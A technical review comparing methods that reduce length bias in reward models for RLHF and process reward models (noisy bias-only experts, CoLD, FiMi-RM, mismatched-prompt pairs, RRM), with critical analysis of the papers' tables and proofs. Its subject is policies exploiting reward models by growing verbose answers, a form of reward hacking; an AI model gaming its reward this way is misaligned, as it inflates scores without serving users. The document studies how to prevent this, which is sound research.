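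Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, found the same problem. When they trained a small model on its own, froze it and used it as the bias-only model, the larger model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They then developed a joint training method, but with two models of the same size, the results were often worse than with no correction. The model meant to capture shortcuts often matched or beat the other model on familiar data, which suggested to them that it had learned complex patterns.

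Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert has 560 million parameters, which is small compared with its partner but five times the size of Sanh and colleagues' main model. It also starts from a pretrained language model that already captures the meaning of text. Limited size alone would probably not keep it from learning content, which is why the noise matters.

In the linear example, embedding noise adds measurement error to content but not to length. Weak noise leaves most of the leakage in place, so the bias-only expert still relies mostly on content. With a noise variance of 1, it gives content a weight of 0.6 and length a weight of 0.2. With a variance of 30, the weights are 0.05 and 0.48.

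Noise that hides individual words may still leave the overall content readable. If the noise on each token is independent, averaging over 200 tokens shrinks it by a factor of about 14, so a network could recover features spread across a whole answer, such as its topic, its tone or whether it is a refusal.

Shen and colleagues do not give the variance of their noise, so readers cannot tell how much content it destroyed. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that embedding noise can leave every word identifiable. Jain and colleagues added small random numbers to token embeddings while fine-tuning language models. At every strength they used for training, the word embedding closest to each noisy vector in their 5,200 sample texts was still that of the original word. The noise also improved the models, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard comparison of answers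 from 29.8% to 64.7%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps a model from fitting details such as formatting, exact wording and text length too closely. Noise this weak could make a bias-only expert better at content and less tied to length, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

Another way to prevent leakage is to withhold the text altogether. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* does this with a fitting network of only about 6,400 parameters that takes an encoding of length as input. However, the network cannot capture padding phrases or other stylistic habits that accompany length, which a language model given noisy text might still detect.

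### Shorter answers and weaker correlations

Shen and colleagues tested their method on two collections of preference pairs, rm-static and HH-RLHF, the second of which the AI company Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They compared three policies: the fine-tuned starting model, the model after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and the model after reinforcement learning with the main expert. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this purpose. The table shows average answer lengths, presumably in characters, since the team capped answers at 512 tokens.

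| Dataset and policy | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with main expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| HH-RLHF, LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| HH-RLHF, Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| rm-static, BLOOMZ | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| rm-static, LLaMA | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| rm-static, Alpaca | 532 | 721 | 617 |

Answers still got longer in every case, but the increase was 51% to 70% smaller than with ordinary PPO. On HH-RLHF, for example, the Alpaca policy's answers were 73 characters longer than its starting model's, compared with 176 under ordinary PPO. The consistency across models and datasets is the best evidence that the method changes behavior.

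The correlation between length and reward also fell for all three reward models. The next table gives rank correlations on the HH-RLHF evaluation data.

| Reward model | Ordinary | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 |

The correlation drops by between 8% (LLaMA) and 39% (BLOOMZ), so the main experts keep most of it. Some of what remains may be legitimate, because longer answers can be better. The size of the original correlation is also a poor predictor of how much length grows during reinforcement learning. BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation and the least growth, while Alpaca had the weakest correlation and by far the most growth.

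Shorter answers are an improvement only if they are at least as good. Human annotators compared the Alpaca policies on HH-RLHF, and the policy trained with the main expert won 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. Its win rate was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with the automated judge AlpacaFarm. Against the starting model, it won only 54.2% in the human evaluation. If these comparisons are consistent, ordinary PPO would win only about 47% against the starting model. Part of the 57.5% may therefore come from ordinary PPO having made the model slightly worse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

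The reward scores are less favorable than the win rates. The team reports that its method raises reward while shortening answers, but this holds for only some of the five reward models used as judges. A third-party model based on GPT-J, the only judge the team did not train, scored the new policies slightly below ordinary PPO in all six comparisons. On HH-RLHF with Alpaca, for example, the average was 0.221, compared with 0.241 for ordinary PPO and 0.191 for the starting model. The GPT-J model may itself be biased toward length, in which case a successful correction would lower its scores. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the shorter answers lost something of value.

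Accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose by less than one point. An ordinary BLOOMZ reward model picked the chosen answer 66.94% of the time. Two variants reached 67.11% and 67.53%, but their labels are ambiguous. Shen and colleagues label the 67.11% variant "w/o PoE", meaning without the product of experts, yet they list an accuracy for its bias-only expert, which a model without the product would not have. They label the 67.53% variant "w/o Input Noise", although they say in the text that both the product and the noise improved accuracy. The labels make more sense if "w/o" is a slip for "with", in which case the product would add 0.17 points and the noise a further 0.42. If the labels are read literally, the best result came from the version without noise.

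### Does the noisy expert respond only to length?

Shen and colleagues assume that the noisy expert captures length and little else. They tested part of this assumption by training a policy against that expert alone. On HH-RLHF, this policy's answers averaged 684 characters, about as long as those from ordinary PPO, but the GPT-J reward model scored them at 0.148, below the starting model. Results on rm-static were similar, with answers averaging 713 characters and scoring 0.152. An expert that rewards padding would produce this pattern, so surface features probably make up a large part of what the noisy expert learned.

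The expert's accuracy points in the other direction. Shen and colleagues varied model size and measured how often each expert picked the chosen answer.

| Model size | Main expert | Bias-only expert | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 57.1% | 56.4% | 0.7 |
| 1.7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 0.5 |
| 3B | 63.2% | 62.3% | 0.9 |
| 7.1B | 67.5% | 66.7% | 0.8 |

The bias-only expert has most likely learned a good deal of content as well as length. Counting tokens is easy, so if the expert responded only to length, a 560-million-parameter model should do about as well as a larger one. Instead, accuracy rises by ten points with model size. A length-only model should also have low accuracy on HH-RLHF, the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* analyzes, because its chosen and rejected answers are almost equally long. Even on the most length-biased of Singhal and colleagues' datasets,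 the rule "the longer answer wins" was right for only 63.1% of pairs, while the bias-only expert reaches 66.7% on HH-RLHF, less than a point behind the main expert. This is an inference from the reported numbers that Shen and colleagues don't draw, and other surface features, such as stock refusals, could account for some of the accuracy.

The inference is strongest for the large bias-only experts. The 560-million-parameter expert's accuracy of 56.4% is low enough to come mainly from surface features. However, the bias-only experts listed for the variants with 67.11% and 67.53% accuracy score 66.73% and 66.58%, about ten points above the 560-million-parameter expert in the size comparison. Those variants may have used a 7-billion-parameter bias-only expert, contrary to the described setup. If so, both experts had the same capacity, the condition under which Clark and colleagues' joint method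 failed in 2020.

The same two figures suggest that the noise was weak. If "w/o" does mean "with", adding noise lowered the bias-only expert's accuracy by only 0.15 points. Noise strong enough to hide the content should have lowered it to roughly the accuracy possible from length alone.

More direct checks would be easy to run. If the second expert responds only to length, it should be right half the time on pairs of equal length, and replacing an answer with unrelated text of the same length should not change the expert's score. The split test from *Bias Fitting* would also show how closely the expert's choices follow length. Shen and colleagues report none of these checks. Their results support the claim that training with a noisy second expert made policies less verbose, but they don't show that the noise confined that expert to length.

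## How much noise is enough: corrupting tokens in step-by-step reward models

Zheng and colleagues provide evidence on how much noise the second expert needs. They varied the noise strength in CoLD (2025, revised in 2026), a method for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. CoLD corrupts the tokens themselves, whereas Shen and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings.

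### Scoring one step at a time

Developers use process reward models mainly for mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The training data has a correctness label for each step instead of preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues used two datasets, PRM800K, which has roughly 800,000 labels written by people, and Math-Shepherd, which has 400,000 automatic labels based on how often a step leads to the correct final answer. The model learns to give each step a score r that predicts its label, with a loss of −log σ(r) for a correct step and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. The trained model can pick the best of N solutions or supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

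To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues lengthened the steps of existing solutions while trying to preserve their meaning. In one version they repeated each step, so in a problem about converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the calculation of r = 3 appeared twice. In the other, the language model DeepSeek reworded each step at greater length, with instructions to keep any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 reworded examples, 95.3% kept their meaning. Existing process reward models tended to score the longer steps higher. The duplicated steps are clearer evidence of length bias, because repeating a sentence gives no reason to trust the step more.

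Not every model that grades math favors long answers. The recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored wordy math answers too low, and always lowering the scores of long steps would make a process reward model with this bias worse. Step graders can also be biased in other ways. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a general language model, grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K. It accepted 83.1% of them, while the human labelers accepted 91.3%. It was especially strict on computation and verification steps, and stricter on later steps in a solution than on earlier ones.

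### Multiplying in training, subtracting in use

CoLD trains a 7-billion-parameter process reward model together with a bias estimator of 0.5 billion parameters, which plays the role of the bias-only expert. The process reward model reads the clean text x and returns a score r(x). The estimator reads a corrupted version x̃ and returns b(x̃). Training fits the correctness labels with the product

combined score = r(x) · σ(b(x̃)).

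Two further terms control which model learns about length. Let ρ_r be the correlation between the process reward model's scores and step length, and ρ_b the same correlation for the estimator. The full loss is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 · ρ_r² − 0.5 · ρ_b².

The first added term pushes the process reward model away from length, and the second pushes the estimator toward it. Shen and colleagues' printed loss has nothing comparable, so there the length effect can end up in either expert. CoLD also gives the estimator a learning rate three times as high. (The printed update rule for the estimator has a sign that would reduce its correlation with length. This looks like a slip, because the total loss has the right sign.)

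Multiplying the scores, unlike adding them, can represent a length bonus only where the process reward model's score is positive. Suppose σ(b) is 0.5 for a short step and 0.8 for a long one. If the process reward model gives a correct step a score of 2, the combined score is 1.0 when the step is short and 1.6 when it is long, so the longer step looks more likely to be correct. For a wrong step with a score of −2, the combined scores are −1.0 and −1.6, so the longer step looks less likely to be correct. This limitation may matter little in practice, because more than 90% of the steps in Murugaboopathy and colleagues' version of PRM800K are correct.

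When the trained model is in use, CoLD subtracts the estimated bias and a separate length penalty:

corrected score = r(x) − c · σ(b(x̃)) − α · length.

Zheng and colleagues justify the change by arguing that the training labels contain the bias, so the model has to fit it first and remove it later. But subtraction can reverse addition, not multiplication. If joint training had already made r(x) independent of length, the subtraction would penalize length again. In the example, with c = 1.1, it would lower the scores of the short and long versions of the correct step from 2 each to 1.45 and 1.12. The researchers' plots show similar score distributions for original and lengthened steps after correction, so any over-correction is probably mild on average.

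### How much text the noise leaves

A language model's vocabulary gives every token a number, its ID. CoLD adds noise to these numbers:

x̃ = floor(clip(x + kε, 0, V − 1)).

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, k is the noise scale, and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution limited to values between −1 and 1. Clipping keeps the result within the vocabulary, and the floor function rounds it down to a whole number. As with embedding noise, the number of tokens stays the same.

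A token survives unchanged only if kε falls between 0 and 1, which means that ε must lie between 0 and 1/k. If ε follows a truncated normal distribution, the probability is

P(unchanged) = (Φ(1/k) − 0.5) / (Φ(1) − Φ(−1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At k = 5 this is 0.079 / 0.683, or about 12%. If draws outside the range are instead set to −1 or 1, the share is about 8%. The table puts the truncated-normal shares beside the published ablation, in which CoLD chose among solutions written by Llama-3-70B. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM-Plus contains variations on grade-school problems.

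| Noise scale k | Tokens unchanged | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 47.2% | 337.9 | 71.4% | 238.2 |
| 5 | 12% | 49.2% | 313.2 | 73.8% | 202.5 |
| 10 | 6% | 48.9% | 308.6 | 73.1% | 200.7 |
| 15 | 4% | 48.8% | 301.1 | 73.5% | 210.8 |

Adding noise raises accuracy by about two points, but the amount of noise makes almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the noise scale. A simpler explanation, based on the shares of unchanged tokens, may be that every noise level they tested already destroys most of the text. In a 50-token step, about six tokens survive at k = 5 and two at k = 15. Even at k = 5, two neighboring tokens both survive only 1.3% of the time. The experiment therefore compares intact text with three nearly unreadable versions, and doesn't test how the method behaves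 when a third or half of the tokens survive.

The formula can't produce light noise. Because of the rounding, any k above 0 and up to 1 leaves half the tokens unchanged and moves the other half down by one ID. At k = 2, only 28% of tokens stay unchanged. To test weaker corruption, researchers would need a different scheme, such as replacing a chosen percentage of tokens at random.

Changed tokens can still carry information. At k = 5, each corrupted ID narrows the original down to ten candidates in a vocabulary of about 150,000. A reader with the list of IDs and enough context could probably reconstruct much of a sentence. The small estimator would have to learn that list from scratch, because neighboring IDs usually have unrelated meanings, so in practice the noise hides the content from it. Digits are an exception because they have consecutive IDs in the vocabulary of Qwen, the model family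 CoLD builds on. The noise therefore often turns one digit into another, which hides whether a calculation is right but may still show that the step contains one.

The ablation fits the idea that noise prevents semantic leakage. Without any correction, the process reward model scored 44.8% on MATH500 and 71.0% on GSM-Plus, and its chosen solutions averaged 555.7 and 324.6 in length. CoLD without noise achieves 90% of the full method's shortening on MATH500 and 71% on GSM-Plus, but only about half of its accuracy gain on MATH500 and a seventh on GSM-Plus. An estimator that reads content would produce this pattern, because subtracting its output would still favor short solutions but would also remove useful judgments. However, the differences are small (two points on MATH500 are ten problems), and the table has no error ranges.

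Zheng and colleagues also examined the estimator directly. It gave similar scores to a correct and an incorrect step of similar length, and it spread its attention almost evenly over the tokens, in nearly the same pattern for two unrelated sentences of equal length. These are a few chosen examples, and the researchers list residual leakage as a limitation. A stronger test would measure how well the estimator separates correct from incorrect steps of equal length.

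### Re-tests of the noisy expert

CoLD's main comparison used sixteen candidate solutions per problem, eight originals and a lengthened version of each. A lengthened solution keeps the original's answer, so a length correction can make the selected solutions considerably shorter just by preferring the original in each pair. Accuracy can change only when the model picks a solution from a different pair.

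With Llama-3-70B's solutions, average accuracy on the two benchmarks was 57.9% without correction, 59.2% with Shen and colleagues' method and 61.5% with CoLD. Shen and colleagues' method lowered accuracy with solutions from two smaller models, MuggleMath-13B and MetaMath-7B. They designed it for preference pairs, so its mixed results on single steps don't show how well it works on those pairs.

A second re-test comes closer to that setting. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO against several reward models. Shen and colleagues' method averaged 63.14 over nine benchmarks on one policy, against 63.31 for an uncorrected reward model, and 57.85 against 56.94 on the other. On AlpacaEval, a comparison of answers that can adjust for length, the method did worse on both policies, with adjusted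 win rates of 11.41% against 13.21% and 3.28% against 3.93%. Li and colleagues describe the method as a second scoring layer that predicts length, so they may have left out the noise and the separate small model. If so, their result is evidence against splitting the score in two but provides little evidence about noise.

Li and colleagues' own method, which penalizes information about length in the reward model's internal state, reached 66.20 and 59.25. In the training data, the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 versus 707 tokens, including the prompt), yet an ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on a separate benchmark. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training with the standard loss produces a length bias even when the data do not favor longer texts. But part of the correlation may come from answers that were longer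 because they were better.

### Which parts of CoLD do the work

Zheng and colleagues removed CoLD's components one at a time. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500 and GSM-Plus for solutions from each of the three models.

| Components | Llama-3-70B | MuggleMath-13B | MetaMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.9% | 44.8% | 44.9% |
| Length penalty only | 57.4% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Estimator only | 58.2% | 44.5% | 48.5% |
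| Estimator and penalty, no joint training | 60.1% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| Joint training and estimator, no penalty | 60.7% | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| All components | 61.5% | 45.9% | 49.3% |

The full method is best in every column, but the gain shrinks from 3.6 points with Llama to 1.1 with MuggleMath. The 4.4-point gain with MetaMath is doubtful. Its uncorrected MATH500 entry, with 30.4% accuracy and a length of 411.1, is identical to MuggleMath's, and its accuracy is at least 5.8 points below every other MetaMath variant. The researchers probably copied the wrong row, in which case the true gain is much smaller. One Llama average also needed correcting, because the paper prints 58.2% for the penalty alone but the two accuracies it lists average 57.4%.

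Developers can also attach the estimator and penalty to an already trained process reward model. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three existing models and solutions from MuggleMath and MetaMath. The selected solutions became shorter in all six combinations, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.4 points. Full CoLD did better when stronger models wrote the solutions. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-v3.1. It cut length by about 30% with both.

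A length penalty, α, is another easy way to get shorter selections, but too strong a penalty lowers accuracy. The best value was 0.0001 for all three models that generated solutions. At 0.1, a 100-token step loses 10 points for its length alone, which outweighs any judgment of correctness. Average accuracy then fell to 53.7% with Llama, 32.6% with MuggleMath and 35.3% with MetaMath, well below the results without any correction. A penalty ten times weaker than the best one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. These comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen settings may look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

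CoLD was also tested on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, to check that the correction had not damaged error detection. It averaged 60.9, compared with 56.5 for a process reward model built on the same model family and trained on PRM800K.

### Withholding the text altogether

The length-only fitting network from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* needs no noise. It is part of FiMi-RM, a method for ordinary reward models that the researchers presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. Training has three stages:

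1. The researchers train a reward model on preference pairs as usual, and it picks up the length bias in the data.
2. They freeze its scores and train the fitting network to predict them from the token count. The network turns the count into 32 sine and cosine values and learns to maximize the correlation between its prediction and the actual score.
3. They continue training the reward model with the usual loss plus the absolute correlation between its score and the network's prediction. Every eight steps they switch between updating the reward model and updating the network, so that the fitted curve follows the changing bias.

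In the second stage, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore over-correct long answers.

The next table shows how often each reward model picked the chosen answer, overall and split by which answer was longer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
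| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap for Gemma and reduces it by two thirds for Qwen, with little change in overall accuracy. In best-of-8 selection with Qwen, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average answer shrank from 638 to 543 characters. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2% with DPO, and from 58.8% to 67.4% with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

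The curve adds little, since replacing the network with a straight line still gave 71.7% in best-of-8 selection. Most of the improvement therefore comes from penalizing the correlation. A polynomial reached 67.1%, which is worse than no correction. FiMi-RM's reward model received about 590 updates, compared with 938 for the ordinary reward model, because the fitting network used the remaining steps. Some of the difference between the two models could come from this shorter training.

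The fitting network cannot read content, but it can still remove content indirectly because length and quality are often related. In the linear example with every constant equal to 1, a score that measures quality exactly has a correlation of 0.5 with length. The reward model must give length a weight of −0.5 to bring that correlation to zero, which reduces the amount of the label it explains from 2.00 to 1.50. CoLD's penalty on ρ_r² also pushes the reward model toward zero correlation. In both methods the ordinary loss counteracts this pressure, so training should stop before the correlation reaches zero. The FiMi-RM paper acknowledges that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, especially when they ask for detail.

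*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the length correction for each prompt. Its reward model has one output for quality, one for length, and a third that uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts. On WebGPT, accuracy was 62.2% for an ordinary reward model, 59.1% after balancing the data by length, 57.9% with a method that removes length equally for all prompts, and 63.2% with the prompt-dependent weight. The prompt-dependent weight improved on the ordinary model by only one point, while the two uniform corrections lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 4.3 points.

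## Pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts

Developers can also weaken length bias without a second model, by adding training pairs in which one answer belongs to a different prompt. The mismatched answer doesn't address the question, so it should lose however long or well formatted it is. The existing dataset supplies all the answers, so nobody has to write, edit or judge anything new.

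### Random answers as losers

Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the three datasets they had also balanced by length. They took an answer that annotators had rejected for a prompt, relabeled it as chosen, and paired it with an answer that annotators had chosen for a different prompt, which they labeled as rejected. These pairs increased the training data by 25%.

The added pairs also partly balance the data by length, without the developer having to discard any pairs. Suppose that chosen answers are on average d tokens longer than rejected ones. In an added pair, the winner is an originally rejected answer and the loser is an originally chosen one, so winners are on average d tokens shorter. With one added pair for every four original ones, the average difference across the data falls to (4d − d) / 5 = 0.6d.

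| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-reward correlation, standard data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-reward correlation, random answers added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on test pairs, standard data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on test pairs, random answers added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Tokens per answer after PPO, standard data | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens per answer after PPO, random answers added | 139 | 256 | 112 |

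Of the changes to reward model training that the team tested, only this one reduced the correlation with length without lowering accuracy. The effect on policies was less consistent. On WebGPT, answers became much shorter, and simulated annotators rated them about as good as those from ordinary training (a 49% win rate). On Stack, length stayed the same, but the new answers won 58% of comparisons. On RLCD, answers were longer than with the ordinary reward model and won only 44%, even though the new reward model's scores correlated less with length.

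### Separating quality from artifacts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed mismatched answers into a full training method at Google DeepMind. They call the result a robust reward model, or RRM. Their starting point is a causal picture in which two quantities determine the preference label:

- S, the contextual signal, is how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt than the other. It depends on the prompt and both answers.
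- A, the artifact, depends only on the two answers. Differences in length, bold type and stock openings belong here.

A good reward model responds to S and ignores A. Training on ordinary preference pairs does not always produce such a model. Suppose that the first answer wins with probability σ(βS·S + βA·A), and that A equals S in every training pair. Only the sum βS + βA then affects the predictions, so weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 1. Real data is less extreme, but the problem is similar.

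Changing the prompt breaks the link because it changes S but not A. Liu and colleagues label the new combinations by three rules. If both answers were written for the prompt, they keep the original label. If only one was, they label that answer as preferred. If neither was, they label the pair a tie. On its own prompt, an answer that annotators rejected therefore beats any answer written for a different prompt. The team assumes the rejected answer is at least acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

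A dataset might contain three prompts: how long to boil an egg, what causes the tides, and a request for a birthday message. Their chosen answers are E+, T+ and B+, and their rejected answers are E−, T− and B−. The egg prompt gives the following examples.

| Pairs shown with the egg prompt | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E+ with E− | E+ wins (original pair) | 1 |
| E+ with each of T+, T−, B+ and B− | E+ wins | 4 |
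| E− with each of T+, T−, B+ and B− | E− wins | 4 |
| Any two of T+, T−, B+ and B− | Tie | 6 |

Each original pair thus gains 14 examples. To find partners for every prompt, the team shuffles the dataset twice and lines up the two shuffled copies with the original. The eight new pairs with a winner have no length difference on average, because the differences in E+ against T− and B− cancel those in E− against T+ and B+. These pairs dilute the original bias toward long answers, whereas Singhal and colleagues' pairs counteract it.

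### Keeping the examples the first model gets wrong

Liu and colleagues used about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public collections and started from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Their model doesn't score answers separately. It reads the prompt with both answers and predicts the probability that the first one is better. Training takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the original pairs.
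2. Generate the 14 additional examples per pair, and have the ordinary model predict the outcome for a random half of them.
3. Keep only the examples where its prediction is off by at least 0.2. The correct value is 1 or 0 when one answer wins and 0.5 for a tie.
4. Combine these with the original pairs, which gives 2.4 million examples, and train a new model in the same way.

These figures imply that about 1.7 million of some 4.9 million examples, or 35%, passed the filter. A pair with an off-topic rejected answer passes only if the first model gave that answer at least a 20% chance of winning. The filter therefore selects off-topic answers that the first model scored relatively highly, and if that model favors length, many of them will be long. This probably explains why chosen answers are shorter on average than rejected ones in the combined data, even though the chosen answer was the longer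 one in about 60% of the original pairs. Adding pairs with no length bias would only have shrunk the original difference.

### Shorter answers and higher adjusted win rates

The team then used both models to select answers and to train policies. The table gives the resulting win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary model and the second for RRM. Length is in characters.

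| Policy | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.87% → 47.68% | 50.14% → 53.19% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.52% → 62.82% | 57.62% → 63.03% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.46% → 52.49% | 41.07% → 43.31% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

Answers became 29% to 42% shorter, and the raw win rate still rose slightly. The much larger gains in the adjusted rate come mostly from reaching a similar raw rate with far less text. A comparison with ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into quality and length parts and corrects only for length, supports this reading. With DPO, ODIN reached an adjusted win rate of 48.29%, a gain over the ordinary model 78% as large as RRM's, and its answers were even shorter than RRM's, at 1,559 characters. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, ODIN scored 8.39 and RRM 8.31, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary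 model.

The pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one account for nearly all of the effect. When the team trained without the ties, the DPO policy's adjusted win rate fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, its average response length changed by one character, and its MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

### The cost in reasoning and safety

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models with four categories, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but not every category improved.

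| Category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |

The 14-point gain on Chat-Hard accounts for most of the improvement. Many rejected answers in that category respond to a similar but different instruction, so they resemble RRM's mismatched answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to detect mismatches rather than from a weaker length bias.

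The loss of accuracy on Reasoning, which covers math and code, raised the error rate from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect math and code less, and that developers can check such answers against known solutions instead of relying on a reward model. A weaker effect of artifacts would explain why RRM brought no gain there, but not why accuracy fell. Accuracy on Reasoning also fell with a 2-billion-parameter model, from 72.30% to 70.08%. For that drop, they suggest instead that reasoning and safety are partly "context-free". A wrong calculation is wrong whatever the prompt, so the method may treat the mistake as an artifact.

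Two other groups later trained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used UltraFeedback, one of the eight collections. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 70,000 pairs sampled from the original 700,000. The second paper also switched to a Bradley-Terry model, which has no built-in way to handle ties, so it penalized the squared score gap on tied pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from an ordinary model to RRM. All four tests started from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

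| Test | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | −0.8 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | −0.1 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Only the gain on Chat-Hard appears in every test. Reasoning accuracy, which fell in the original test, rose in the re-runs with this model but fell by 5.9 points with Srivastava and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. Safety accuracy fell in two of the four tests, including by 14.3 points with Lu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model. Groups that test a method as a baseline may tune it less carefully than its inventors, so these figures could overstate the losses. Still, the results vary enough to make it hard to predict which category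 will lose accuracy on new data.

The labelling rules could make safety worse. Suppose a user asks how to break into a car, and the rejected answer explains how. A refusal written for a different harmful request, such as "I can't help with that", would be the better answer, but RRM's rules mark it as off-topic and the break-in instructions as the winner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix and propose that future versions use a safety model to remove examples with unsafe winners, or an AI judge to check examples against rules on safety, style and factuality.

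### What the proof leaves out

Liu and colleagues also give a short proof that training on the original and augmented examples removes the artifact's influence on the label. They argue that if the artifact A influenced the label, the two would be statistically dependent both when the two answers are fixed and when S is fixed. In the augmented examples, A and the label are independent in both cases, so A cannot influence the label.

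The first statement is always true when A is a property such as length, because fixing the two answers also fixes their token counts, and a constant is independent of everything. It would be true even if annotators always picked the longer answer.

The second statement holds for the augmented examples because the researchers assigned the labels that way. The training data still includes the original pairs with their original labels, which favor length if the annotators did. A flexible model can learn one rule for each kind of pair. For example, a reward model could give every off-topic answer a score of −5 and score on-topic answers, which average around 0, exactly as before. An average on-topic answer would then beat an off-topic one with a probability above 99%, and two off-topic answers would tie. Comparisons between on-topic answers would not change, so the bonus for length would remain.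 If the original labels favor length, this biased model would fit the training data better than an unbiased one.

The definition of an artifact, A, is also too broad. It includes everything about the answers that doesn't depend on the prompt, including clear writing and true statements as well as padding. In the egg example, T+ might correctly explain that the Moon's gravity causes the tides, while T− says the wind does. The method labels them as a tie. If the reward model generalized this to all prompts, it would give less weight to accuracy when someone does ask about the tides.

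The two-rule solution would prevent both this harm and the benefit, because a reward model that treats off-topic answers as a separate case still prefers true statements to false ones and long answers to short ones. The method can reduce length bias only if the model applies what it learns from off-topic pairs to on-topic ones, and then it may also become indifferent to truth in on-topic answers.

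### Whether off-topic pairs are too easy

Some evidence suggests that reward models treat mismatched answers as a separate, easy case. When Singhal and colleagues plotted the score gaps of all training pairs on WebGPT, the added pairs formed a separate, high-confidence group, while the original pairs stayed roughly where they had been. Liu and colleagues filtered their examples because they expected most of them to be too easy to teach the model much.

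Recognizing mismatched answers also seems to be of little help in predicting which of two on-topic answers people prefer. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. A smaller error indicates a better match between answer and prompt. In 300 preference pairs, people had chosen the better-matching answer only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance.

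However, results from best-of-N selection show that some of the training effect does carry over to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Among 8 candidates per prompt, RRM picked answers that were 42% shorter on average. All the candidates responded to their own prompt, so a model with two separate rules would have kept picking the long ones.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using a planted artifact. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen answers and trained both models on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval-2 prompt, added the prefix to a random 5% to 50% of them, and counted how often each model picked an answer with the prefix. RRM did so less often than the ordinary model. A similar test with an emoji at the end of the answer gave the same result.

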